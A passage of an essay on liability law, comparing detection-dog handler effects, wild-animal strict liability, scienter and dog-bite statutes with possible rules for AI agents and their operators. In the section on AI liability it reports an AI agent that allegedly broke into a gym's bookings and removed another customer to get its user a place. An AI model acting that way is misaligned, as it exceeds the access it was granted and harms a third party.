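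In the test, each dog walked along lines of 18 bricks. Two bricks in each line held tiger droppings, and most of the others held the droppings of other animals or an empty vial. The handlers did not know which bricks held what. Each dog searched eight lines with each handler, and so had 16 targets to find with each. Five dogs started with Handler 1 and four with Handler 2, so that practice would not favour either handler.

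With Handler 1 the dogs found 85% of the targets on average, and with Handler 2 they found 48%. No dog did better with the stranger, but the loss was very uneven:

| Dogs | Targets found with the familiar handler | Targets found with the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Three dogs | 100% each | 100% each |
| Three dogs | 100%, 94% and 69% | 50%, 63% and 19% |
| Three dogs | 94%, 75% and 38% | None |

The three dogs in the last row did not work for Handler 2, although one of them had found 15 of its 16 targets with Handler 1. The researchers had scored each dog before the test for traits such as friendliness and fearfulness, but they found no pattern in these scores that explained which dogs coped with the change. An employer would therefore have had to try a dog with a new handler to find out whether they worked well together.

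The dogs were distracted more of the time with Handler 2, and the more distracted a dog was, the fewer targets it found. They also improved from session to session with Handler 1 but not with Handler 2. False alerts hardly differed between handlers, as the dogs correctly ignored 97% of the other bricks with Handler 1 and 99% with Handler 2. The 99% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a dog that refuses to work never gives a false alert.

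This is the strongest evidence that a dog's score depends partly on its handler, but the experiment was small and used people and dogs who did not do this work professionally. Handler 1 had also taught the dogs the whole task, including her exact way of giving commands, so the results cannot separate the effect of a familiar person from the effect of the person who trained them. Only one handler was a stranger to the dogs, so part of the difference may be due to her in particular.

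The experiment was also too short to show how quickly the dogs would have adjusted. The new pairs practised for half an hour, whereas the British accreditation scheme suggests three weeks for an experienced handler taking over a working dog. Jamieson and colleagues mention that Belgian military teams count as fully operational two weeks after a change of handler. If most of the loss disappears in that time, requiring new pairs to train together for a few weeks might be enough. If the loss varies as much between dogs as it did in this experiment, somebody has to test each new pair.

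Working handlers have little doubt that the handler affects how a dog performs. For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) interviewed explosives-dog handlers at two of the three sites where Karpinsky and her co-authors ran their trial. One handler contrasted the dog with a gun, which fires the same way whoever holds it. This handler had lent the dog to a colleague and said that it would work but not give 100%, because "it requires that emotional connection". Another said that a dog senses its handler's frustration and becomes frustrated too. Several described training as a way to learn to read one particular dog.

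These interviews help explain what may go wrong when the handler changes, but they don't measure how often it does. Handlers have an interest in believing that nobody could replace them. Sucher and colleagues also found that some handlers' ideas about how odours move and decay do not fit the research. Still, the remark about the gun gives a simple way to decide what needs a joint test. If an instrument gives the same result in anybody's hands, an examiner can test it without its operator.

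### Aldo's certificate and the US Supreme Court

American courts have had to decide how much to trust a dog's record after the dog changes handlers. The leading case is *Florida v. Harris*, which the US Supreme Court decided in February 2013. This account follows the opinion published by FindLaw.

In June 2006, William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its number plate had expired. Harris was shaking and had an open can of beer. When he refused a search, Wheetley walked a German shepherd called Aldo around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, and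 this time Wheetley found nothing of interest.

Under the US Constitution, the first search was lawful only if Wheetley had probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. That depended mainly on whether Aldo was reliable. In 2004 Aldo completed a 120-hour course with a different handler, and Wheetley completed a 160-hour course with a different dog. A private company certified Aldo that year. He and Wheetley became partners in 2005, took a 40-hour course together, and then trained for four hours a week. Aldo's one-year certificate had expired well before the stop, but Florida did not require one.

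Under the British rules for private explosives dogs, the pair would have had no accreditation, because the certificate had expired and predated their partnership. The Florida Supreme Court also considered the evidence insufficient, but for a different reason. It required the prosecution to produce records of Aldo's work on the road, including every alert after which nobody found drugs. The judges thought such records could expose a handler who cued the dog. Wheetley could not meet this requirement because he had kept records only of alerts that led to an arrest.

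The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges should weigh all the evidence rather than insist on a fixed list of documents. She gave field records little weight because they miss some of a dog's errors and count some correct alerts as errors. Standard 092 later gave unconfirmed alerts similarly little weight.

Suppose a dog sniffs 100 cars, 20 of which contain drugs. It alerts at 16 of those 20 and at eight of the others. A complete log of alerts would show eight failures out of 24, but only five of those were false alerts. The other three cars had carried drugs that morning, so the dog was right to respond to the smell. The log would not show the four cars with drugs that the dog missed, because the police had no reason to search them. A log limited to arrests, like Wheetley's, would also leave out the eight failures, so the dog would appear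 to have made no errors.

The designers of a controlled test know where the drugs are, so they can count both kinds of mistake. Kagan therefore concluded that "the better measure of a dog's reliability" comes from such tests. A court may presume that a dog's alert gives probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs. The defendant can bring evidence against this presumption, for example to show that the test was too easy, that the dog or handler did badly in it, or that the officer cued the dog on the day.

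Kagan's reasoning about field records is convincing, but a controlled test is only better if the handler can't influence the result. Wheetley's weekly exercises are a poor example of such a test. He hid the drugs himself and left some cars or buildings empty, and according to the logs, Aldo always found what was there. Since Wheetley presumably knew where the drugs were when he led Aldo past them, the perfect record could reflect Aldo's nose, Wheetley's body language or both. Harris's lawyers didn't question whether the training had used enough blind tests until the case reached the Supreme Court. That was too late, and the Court left the point undecided.

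In *Florida v. Harris*, the Supreme Court also did not decide how well a dog's record carries over to a new handler. Kagan counted Aldo's first course and his old certificate in his favour, along with his later training with Wheetley. Her presumption applies when an organisation has certified "a dog", and she did not say whether the handler has to be the same. An American state can require dogs and handlers to be certified as pairs, as South Dakota does, but the ruling does not require states to do so.

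### When the dog repeats the officer's hunch

Cueing is particularly damaging in police work because an alert is supposed to add evidence to the officer's suspicion. Suppose half of the cars an officer finds suspicious contain drugs, and a dog alerts at 90% of the cars with drugs and 10% of those without. Out of 100 suspicious cars, it will alert at 45 with drugs and five without, so an alert raises the chance that a car contains drugs from 50% to 90%. If the dog instead picks up the officer's suspicion and alerts at every car, the chance stays at 50% after an alert.

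Some dogs may alert nearly every time their handlers suspect drugs. Gunnar Fulmer, a dog handler with the police in Walla Walla, Washington, told NPR that "about 99 percent of the time we get an alert" when the dogs come out. He said this was because the officers already know what is in the car. That may be true, but a dog that agreed with every hunch would produce the same figure. In an Arizona case that Ensminger and Papet describe, a dog alerted at nearly every car. The trial judge wrote that if almost all of the cars really had drugs or their odour in them, "it is hard to see why a dog would be necessary".

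The Arizona judge noticed the pattern in the dog's field records. Such records cannot show how often a dog is wrong, for the reasons Kagan gave. But a log of every search, including those without an alert, can show whether the dog ever disagrees with its handler, and Ensminger and Papet recommend keeping one. The best evidence would probably be a blind test together with such a log.

Kagan expected police forces to want accurate dogs anyway, since false alerts waste officers' time and expose them to unnecessary risk. But Andy Falco, a former police dog handler who now testifies for defendants, told NPR that some departments care mainly about how much money they can seize from cars after an alert. For such a department, a dog that alerts too often is more useful than an accurate one. Neither gave figures on how common such departments are, but this incentive is a good reason not to let the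 force that will use the dog design the test.

Defendants have difficulty proving that a handler cued a dog during a particular search. Before 2013, courts mostly rejected such claims, according to Ensminger and Papet, and some judges accepted that only the handler could tell whether the dog had alerted. Video has sometimes helped defendants. In a 2008 Nebraska case, the recording showed the dog trying to return to the police car after one lap of a minivan. The deputy pulled it back to the rear bumper, where it briefly sat down. A defence expert pointed out that the deputy had raised his hand just before the dog sat. The court watched the recording and found the alert unreliable.

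In 2010 an Iowa court took a less careful view. The handler had walked backwards in front of the dog, tapping the vehicle and repeating "Drugs!", but the court reasoned that he could not have cued the dog to the right place unless he already knew that the drugs were there. Ensminger and Papet reject this argument. The church experiment supports them, because its handlers did not know where any drugs were, and believing that a piece of red paper marked them was enough to affect the results.

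### Making the test blind

Most of an exam under Standard 092 can be single-blind. Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* that the evaluator, who knows where the target is, can then give away its location to both the handler and the dog. In a real search nobody present knows the location, and only a double-blind test reproduces that condition.

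Even a careful design can fail if the handler has outside knowledge. *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula* (2026) describes a German trial of a dog trained to find adders. The dog went to the right place during a search that was meant to be double-blind, but the researchers did not count this as independent evidence because the handler knew the area from earlier surveys and had unintentionally steered the dog there. In the church, the handlers' expectations produced false alerts, while in this trial the handler's influence produced a correct one. Such influence is harder to notice when the result is correct because people rarely investigate successes, and an ordinary examiner would have credited the dog with the find.

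Handlers also have expectations about the test. If every exam contains something to find, a handler who has found nothing will keep looking until the dog does something that could pass for an alert. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed a certification test for a police dog association in the Pacific Northwest to prevent this. He rolls dice beforehand to decide which cars or suitcases will contain drugs, and nobody in the room during the search knows the result. Sometimes several searches in a row contain no drugs. Helfers told NPR that some new teams failed when this happened because the handlers "didn't trust their dog" and kept going around the car.

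Empty searches are difficult even for handlers who have no suspect in mind. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of participatory science dog teams* (2025), a trial of dogs that search for the eggs of an invasive insect, teams took significantly longer to search a line-up with no eggs than one with eggs. The dogs had no signal for "nothing here", so the handlers had to decide whether the line-up was empty or the dog had missed something. An exam without empty searches would not have tested that decision.

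To find out whether another kind of work needs a joint test, an examiner can change the human, as Jamieson and her co-authors did, preferably using more than one stranger. At the joinery firm, ten managers could each supervise a copy of the purchasing agent as it works through the same job lists. Some lists would lead the agent into a bad order, but neither the managers nor the person running the session would know which ones. If all ten managers let through about the same number of bad orders, naming the office manager on a licence would add paperwork with little benefit. A joint test is justified where changing the human measurably changes the result, and it has to prevent that human's expectations from influencing the result.

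## Strict liability: wild animals and dog-bite laws

A government could make somebody pay whenever an agent does harm, instead of testing agents and operators. English judges have treated the keepers of wild animals this way since at least the seventeenth century. The keeper, meaning the person who owns or possesses the animal, pays for the harm it does, and the injured person doesn't have to show that the keeper was careless.

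### The elephant and the camel

The leading case is *Filburn v People's Palace and Aquarium* (1890), in which Filburn sued over injuries from an elephant the company was exhibiting. The jury found that the company had not known the elephant was dangerous, as Putney recounts in *Section 42 Injuries By Wild Animals*. The company had to pay anyway, because elephants as a class are dangerous.

In the Court of Appeal case *McQuaker v. Goddard* (1940), Lord Justice MacKinnon quoted the rule that Lord Justice Bowen had set out in *Filburn*. Bowen wrote that "people must not be wiser than the experience of mankind." If experience shows that a class of animal is dangerous, anyone who keeps one takes the risk of any damage it does, even if that individual is tame. If the class is harmless, the keeper is strictly liable only after learning that the particular animal is likely to do harm.

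McQuaker lost his own claim because the judges classed camels as domestic animals. A zoo camel had put its head over a wire fence and bitten his hand badly, but nobody proved that the zoo's owner knew this camel might bite. The same ignorance had not protected the People's Palace, because its elephant was classed as wild. The judges expressed sympathy for McQuaker, but they relied on evidence that no wild camels exist anywhere in the world. That evidence was wrong, since a small number live in the deserts of China and Mongolia.

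Parliament later kept the rule but changed the definition of a dangerous animal. Under section 2(1) of the *Animals Act 1971*, any keeper of an animal of a "dangerous species" is liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if it meets two conditions. First, it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands. Second, its fully grown animals are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. Camels now meet the first condition even though they are domesticated elsewhere, so McQuaker would have had a better chance under the Act.

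The American rule is similar. Section 22 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law on injuries, makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it causes. The section, as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. In California, judges tell juries that keepers of wild animals are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals", according to Justia's *CACI No. 461* (2003). The victim must prove only that the defendant owned, kept or controlled the animal and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing the victim's harm.

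### Why a tame elephant still counts as wild

In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (Queen's Bench Division, 1957), a dog upset a tame Burmese circus elephant at a funfair. The elephant knocked down a booth and injured one of the married couple who worked there. The circus lost the case, even though it had trained the elephant and somebody else had brought in the dog. Casebriefs summarises the rule as follows: the owner of an animal from a wild class is strictly liable for what it does when out of control, even if the animal is tame and trained.

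Strict liability can seem unfair to the owner of a gentle elephant, but it means the injured person doesn't have to argue about the animal's character, on which the owner has nearly all the evidence. A certificate of good behaviour would also be no defence. The result in *Behrens* would have been the same even if the circus had had its elephant examined every year with the same keeper.

Judges in British-ruled Asia disagreed about whether people who kept elephants should be strictly liable for the harm they did in countries where elephants were working animals. In *Mankara Kovilagam Manager Vedapuratti* (1911), a man had borrowed two elephants for a temple procession, and one gored the other to death. The Madras High Court held both the borrower and the owner of the attacking elephant liable, without asking whether they had known it was vicious. A judge in Burma had refused to apply such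 a rule because people there used elephants so widely that it would be "manifestly unjust". The Madras judges replied that liability depends on the nature of the class of animal, not on how many people use it. There is now a similar disagreement about AI, which may be both risky and very widely used.

### Limits and defences

Under the *Animals Act 1971*, a keeper pays nothing if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. If the victim was partly to blame, the court reduces the damages. A trespasser usually gets nothing, unless the keeper was using the animal to guard people or property and doing so was unreasonable.

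A keeper's employee does not count as voluntarily accepting a risk that comes with the job. *Animals*, a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, gives the example of a zoo that encouraged its staff to bond with the tigers, which meant regularly going into the cage. A tiger killed one of the employees, and his dependants could recover damages.

The English rule covers more kinds of accident than the American one. According to the Oxford University Press chapter, a keeper in England would be liable if an elephant slipped or stumbled and broke something. In the United States, the harm must come from a dangerous tendency that is characteristic of the animal or that its possessor has reason to know about, as Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) explains. The owner of the stumbling elephant could argue that clumsiness is not what makes elephants dangerous. American courts had also more often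 held governments that run zoos liable only for negligence, according to an Alaska Legislature file from 1989–90.

Under the English Act, someone who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper, and so can still be liable for it, until another person takes it on. A similar rule for AI agents would stop an operator from avoiding liability by abandoning an agent that is still running, but it would not help a victim who could not identify the operator.

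### California's dog-bite statute

The old common law treated dogs as domestic animals, so a victim normally had to prove that the keeper knew the dog was dangerous. According to *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025), about 36 US states have passed laws that drop this requirement for at least some injuries.

California's dog-bite law is section 3342 of its Civil Code, which the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Veterinary Public Health* page prints in full. A dog's owner is liable to anyone it bites in a public place or lawfully in a private one, regardless of whether the dog had been vicious before or the owner knew of it. A postal worker bitten at the front door can therefore claim even if the dog had no history of aggression. The statute covers only bites, so a cyclist whom the dog knocks over without biting cannot use it.

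Section 3342 partly exempts police and military dogs. Someone bitten while the dog is helping to catch a suspect, investigate a crime, execute a warrant or defend a person cannot sue the agency under that section. But a bystander who had nothing to do with the incident still can, and the exemption applies only if the agency has adopted a written policy on when to use its dogs. A legislature could similarly exempt operators of AI agents from strict liability for certain work if they first set written rules for it.

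The statute also gives little protection to people who look after dogs for a living. In the Supreme Court of California's *Marta Priebe v. Russell Nelson* (2006), a kennel worker had walked a boarded Staffordshire terrier twice a day for two weeks without trouble before it mauled her foot and ankle. The court held that she could not use the dog-bite statute, because a kennel worker accepts the risk of bites as part of the job. She could still try to prove that the owner knew of a particular danger and had not told her.

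Other states limit strict liability differently. In Colorado it applies only to serious injury or death, and the owner is exempt if the dog was working as a hunting, herding, farm or predator-control dog on the owner's land or under the owner's control. In Florida an owner can usually avoid liability for a bite on the owner's property by displaying a readable sign with the words "Bad Dog", unless the victim is under six.

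### Pets and working animals in Germany

German law gives keepers of working animals much broader relief. Under section 833 of the Civil Code (*BGB*), whoever keeps an animal must compensate people for injuries and property damage it causes. This liability is strict for pets. But if a domestic animal serves its keeper's occupation, business or livelihood, the keeper can avoid liability by proving that they supervised it with reasonable care, or that the damage would have happened even with such care.

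The Lifescape Project's *Rewilding in Germany* (2026), a legal guide for conservationists, lists farm animals, shepherd dogs and guide dogs as working animals. Exotic animals in a private zoo stay under the strict rule even if the zoo is a business, because they are not domestic. The rule for working animals is still tougher than ordinary negligence, because the keeper has to prove care and is liable if the evidence is missing or unclear.

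To identify the keeper, German courts ask who decides what happens to the animal, who benefits from it, who pays for its upkeep and insurance, and who bears the financial risk. An entry in an official register is not conclusive. A company can be a keeper, and one animal can have several. Someone who agrees to supervise the animal on the keeper's behalf is a "guardian" and is also liable unless they can prove they supervised it properly. The victim may claim against either, and whoever pays can recover a share from the other. A keeper who relies on a guardian for a working animal must show that they chose, instructed and supervised that person properly.

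These tests would fit the joinery firm's purchasing agent well. The firm decides what the agent does, profits from it and pays for it, so the firm would probably be the keeper, even though it only subscribes to software that another company owns. The office manager would be closer to a guardian. Since the agent works for a business, the firm could avoid paying for the fallen shelf if it proved that it had supervised the agent properly. That would be hard to prove if the agent could order load-bearing brackets for $40 without anyone checking the order. A rule modelled on California's statute, which makes the owner liable, might instead make the software company pay.

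Section 833 applies only when the harm comes from the animal's independent behaviour. If carriage horses injure someone while following the coachman's instructions, their keeper may not be liable under this section, though ordinary negligence rules still apply. An AI version of this rule would have to distinguish a bad order that the agent chose to place from one the manager told it to place. That would be difficult if the manager gave an instruction like "keep costs down" and the agent had to interpret it.

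### Why the keeper pays

One reason for strict liability is that the keeper created the danger and the neighbours had no say in it. Bowen compared the keeper of a dangerous animal to anyone who brings onto their land a hazard that would not naturally be there. The keeper also controls the danger, because only the keeper can build a better fence, use a shorter lead or decide not to have the animal. The Supreme Court of California described the dog-bite statute as a way to stop dogs from becoming a hazard to the community by placing the duty on their owners.

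Lawyers also argue that whoever benefits from an animal should bear its costs, and that a keeper can insure in advance more easily than a passer-by can. England goes further for certain banned breeds, requiring insurance as a condition of keeping an exempted dog. The German exception fits badly with the argument from benefit, because it gives a business that earns money from its animals an easier rule than someone who keeps a pet.

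Economists also argue that the liability rule affects how much of a risky activity people choose to do. Suppose elephant rides earn a circus £20,000 a year in profit but cause £30,000 a year in injuries on average, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a careful circus pays for none of those injuries, so the rides continue. Under strict liability, it would lose £10,000 a year and stop the rides.

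The same calculation can also count against strict liability. If visitors get £15,000 of value from the rides beyond what they pay, the total benefit is £35,000, which is more than the harm. Strict liability will then end a worthwhile activity unless the circus can raise its prices. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which of these two cases it resembles.

### Should the same rule apply to AI?

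An Australian told an AI agent to get him a place in a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the gym's bookings and removed another customer. Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) uses the episode to introduce the central dispute over whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents do or only for harm they carelessly failed to prevent. Even the wild-animal rule would not have helped the customer who lost the place, because section 22 of the *Restatement* covers only physical harm. Strict liability for agents that mostly move money and data would require a broader rule.

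Support for stricter rules is strongest in Europe. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI companies to be liable for harm from their models, as makers of other products are (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

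Much of the debate concerned an AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew. It would have made carelessness easier to prove without imposing strict liability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework only for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His suggestion is closer to the wild-animal rule than van Sparrentak's proposal is, because it singles out one dangerous class of models.

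In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) objects to strict liability for AI as a whole because a treadmill with AI in it does not pose the same risk as a demolition robot. Animal law partly answers this objection. Germany applies one strict liability rule to all pets, from budgerigars to mastiffs, and keepers of harmless pets lose little by it because they seldom have any harm to pay for. The maker of a safe treadmill would likewise face few claims. Strict liability can therefore cover a class that includes harmless members, although there is less reason to depart from the normal rule for them.

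Henderson's second objection is that existing rules work better than critics assume. Courts have long used negligence and product liability to deal with new technologies, and legislatures can write special laws for AI that might cause a catastrophe. Insurance could cover most of the losses that AI causes but nobody is liable for.

The third objection is that no theory of injury law can justify one system for AI and another for everything else. If the office manager had chosen the weak bracket herself, the customer with the injured arm would have to prove carelessness. Because software chose it, strict liability for AI would remove that requirement. This is a good argument against a rule that applies only because a product contains AI, but a weaker one against a rule for a class of agents that has proved unusually dangerous. The law justifies treating elephants differently from camels on the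 same ground.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American judges are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Without it, victims would have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is difficult while nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable, but Calo thinks negligence claims can still push companies to take better precautions, as they have in computer security.

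The *Restatement* supports Calo's prediction. Apart from animals, it reserves strict liability mainly for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. These must carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and they must not be in common use. The second condition becomes harder to meet as more businesses run AI agents. The judge in Burma was persuaded by a similar point about the number of working elephants.

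Negligence may also be easier to prove than it sounds. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the software. Lior thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy their models should share it if their choices contributed to the harm. A wild-animal rule would instead place responsibility first on the operator.

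### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive already imposes a form of strict liability on software makers. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness. A company that builds an AI agent or sells one under its own brand is a manufacturer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The manufacturer cannot use a contract term to avoid a victim's claim.

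Under the EU's product liability directive, the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, whereas someone injured by a wild animal does not have to prove a defect. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive covers physical and psychological injury and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. According to ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers in October 2026 that they would bear any losses if they gave an agent their login details.

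Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. Many seem likely to be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

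The choice of rule would decide who pays for the joinery customer's injured arm:

| Rule applied to the purchasing agent | Who pays | What the customer has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The firm, if it was careless | Carelessness, and that it caused the injury |
| The English rule for wild animals | The firm, however careful it was | That the agent caused the injury |
| The German rule for working animals | The firm, unless it proves proper supervision | That the agent caused the injury |
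| The EU directive | The company that built the agent or sells it under its brand | A defect, and that it caused the injury |

### Who defines the class, and who changes the agent

A class-wide rule needs no certificate, though someone has to define the class. Nobody had to examine the People's Palace elephant or its keeper, and no official had to renew anything when the keeper changed.

The law classifies animals in several ways. The judges in *McQuaker* heard witnesses on the nature of camels, and the 1971 Act supplies a general definition. Britain also has an official list of dangerous wild animals, used for licensing rather than liability, which includes wild boar, ostriches and monkeys, according to Eden District Council's *Dangerous wild animals*. Under the *Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976*, a local authority may license only a "suitable person" to keep them. Courts can also divide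 a species. In the Washington Court of Appeals' *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, a man hurt by a ram asked for strict liability for rams, though not for sheep in general.

An official list of dangerous AI agents could classify them by their abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or by their permissions, such as spending money without approval. If the list were based on permissions, the joinery firm could get its agent off the list by requiring approval for every order. If it were based on abilities, the firm would depend on the developer for that. Either way, officials would have to update the list far more often than a list of animals, and without the centuries of experience Bowen referred to.

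A breeder does not keep changing a dog after selling it. The new owner can train it, fence it in and learn its habits, so it is fair to hold the owner responsible for what it does next. The developer of an AI agent, however, may replace the underlying model every few weeks. An overnight change could move the agent into a more dangerous class even though the firm using it has kept the same settings. If only the keeper were liable, the firm would be responsible for a danger it had neither created nor noticed. The EU directive addresses part of this problem. As Januschewsky explains, manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as they control the software. If lawmakers also adopt strict liability for operators, they should let an operator who has paid a victim recover the money from the developer when an update caused the harm.

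## Scienter: liability for a danger the keeper knew about

The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only for a danger the keeper knew about, unless a statute such as a dog-bite law applies. Lawyers call this knowledge scienter. Under a similar rule for AI agents, ordinary negligence law would govern most operators, and only those who had learned that their agent was dangerous would be strictly liable.

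### What the keeper has to know

The American rule is section 23 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces. An owner or possessor is strictly liable for physical harm if the animal has a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, the owner or possessor knows or has reason to know of it, and the harm results from it. For example, an owner who knows that a dog bites strangers has to pay if it bites a visitor, however securely the owner had tied it up. If the dog knocks the visitor over while chasing a ball, the visitor has to prove negligence. Under section 25, a court reduces the damages if the victim was careless.

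A tendency can be abnormal for one category and normal for a narrower one. For example, a typical ram is more dangerous than most sheep but no more dangerous than most rams. The *Restatement*'s commentary suggests that courts might one day treat the more dangerous sex of a species separately, and the Washington Court of Appeals considered doing so in the case of the man hurt by a ram. According to Lexplug's *Jay H. Rhodes v. Rodney MacHugh*, the judges declined and still required the owner to know that the particular animal was dangerous. They thought negligence law was adequate for rams because it already requires care in proportion to the animal's character. They also noted that farmers need male animals for breeding.

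American courts also differ on how much a dog's breed matters. Georgia's courts presume that every dog is harmless, whatever its breed. Clausen Miller's *Free Bite?* reports that an Indiana appeals court treated owners as knowing the dangerous tendencies of their dog's breed, even if their own dog had never attacked anyone.

In England, section 2(2) of the *Animals Act 1971* contains the rule for domestic animals. The victim has to prove three things:

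1. The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or the damage was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
2. That likelihood or severity was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
3. The keeper knew of those characteristics.

In *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), the High Court of Justice took "likely" here to mean "reasonably to be expected". It also confirmed that a keeper who knows how the species behaves need not have seen this particular animal behave that way. But the keeper must actually know, because the Act has no equivalent of the American "reason to know".

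### The horses that bolted

The leading case on section 2(2) is *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home from work in Devon when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. It was one of three horses belonging to Andrew and Susan Henley. Something had terrified the horses, though nobody found out what. They had pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, trampled through tall bracken and run about a mile to the main road.

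A county court judge rejected Mirvahedy's claim that the Henleys had been careless with their fencing, which left the claim under section 2(2). In the House of Lords, nobody disputed that the damage was of the kind that section covers or that the Henleys knew how frightened horses behave. The Henleys argued that they were not liable because bolting is normal for a terrified horse. Mirvahedy answered that horses bolt through fences only when something has terrified them, so the behaviour occurs only "in particular circumstances".

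Earlier judges had read the words both ways, as the National Archives' *Bodey v Hall* explains. The House of Lords chose Mirvahedy's reading by three votes to two, according to the Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses*. The Henleys were strictly liable even though they had fenced the field adequately.

Lord Nicholls, in the majority, admitted that this reading excludes very little, since almost any dangerous behaviour occurs in some particular circumstances. His one example of an excluded case was a cow that stumbles and falls on someone. The injury will probably be severe because the cow is heavy, but it is heavy all the time, not only in particular circumstances. He said that people who keep an animal they know to be dangerous in some circumstances could fairly bear the risk, but that the ordinary risks of common animals might equally be part of the "give and take of life".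 He called the wording of section 2(2) "opaque" and left the policy choice to Parliament.

Liability can depend on what the animal was doing, as the *Schoultz* case shows. In December 2015, a taxi hit a loose mare on a dual carriageway in Surrey, and a passenger, Sofia Schoultz, suffered a severe brain injury. The mare's owner admitted knowing that frightened horses run, but denied that the mare had been frightened. The judge rejected the argument by Schoultz's barrister that any level of fear would be enough. According to the New Law Journal's *Schoultz v Ball and others* (2022), the judge decided that the harm was due to a large, heavy animal standing where it should not have been. Schoultz's injuries were no less serious than Mirvahedy's, but the owner was not liable under the Act because Schoultz could not prove that panic had caused the accident.

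### A dog does not get one free bite

A dog's owner can be liable for the dog's first bite, as the Supreme Court of Georgia held in *Steagald v. Eason* (2017). In 2011 Joshua Eason moved into his parents' house with a pit bull called Rocks. On the first day, Rocks snapped at Eason's mother when she tried to feed him, and later at a neighbour, Gary Steagald. About a week later Rocks bit Lori Steagald on the arm and leg, injuring her seriously.

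A lower court dismissed the case because Rocks had only behaved menacingly and had not attacked anyone before. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. A jury could reasonably treat the snapping as attempts to bite, and someone who knows that a dog has tried to bite may know that it is likely to bite. The earlier incident does not have to match the later one exactly, as long as it would have led a prudent person to expect what happened.

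In New York, a dog's growling may be enough to show that its owners should have known it was dangerous. In *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025), a New York Court of Appeals case, a dog ran out of a house and bit a postal worker named Flanders on the shoulder. One of its owners testified that he had never seen it growl. But two of Flanders's colleagues described it snarling, slamming into the windows and trying to bite them through the glass, and they thought anyone at home would have noticed. The court held that this evidence was enough for a trial on whether the owners should have known.

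The saying about "one free bite" is partly true, but under scienter an owner escapes liability for a dog's first bite only if they had no warning that it was dangerous. In the New York case *Collier v Zambito*, the owner had received no complaints about the dog before it bit a boy, and even the boy's mother had found it friendly. The claim failed, though the court added that owners do not automatically get "one free bite".

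### When an employee's knowledge counts

The keeper of a working animal is often a company, and the person who learns about a danger is an employee. Under section 2(2), the keeper is treated as knowing whatever an employee learned while in charge of the animal, even if the employee never passed it on. If a groom learns that a horse kicks when approached from behind, then leaves the job without telling anyone, the stable is still treated as knowing. The stable is not automatically treated as knowing what its bookkeeper saw, because the bookkeeper was never in charge of the horse.

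A similar rule applies to families. If a 15-year-old owns a dog and knows that it chases cyclists, the head of the household counts as knowing too.

A security company would therefore count as knowing what its employed dog handler has learned about the dog. A self-employed handler in possession of the dog is also its keeper, but under the Act's wording the company that owns the dog does not automatically count as knowing what that handler knows. A rule for AI agents copied from the Act would let an operator avoid being treated as knowing about a danger by hiring an outside firm to watch its agents, so the rule should cover contractors as well. It should also cover monitoring software, because no employee learns anything if one program flags what another has done and nobody reads the warning.

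### An agent that deletes wedding photographs

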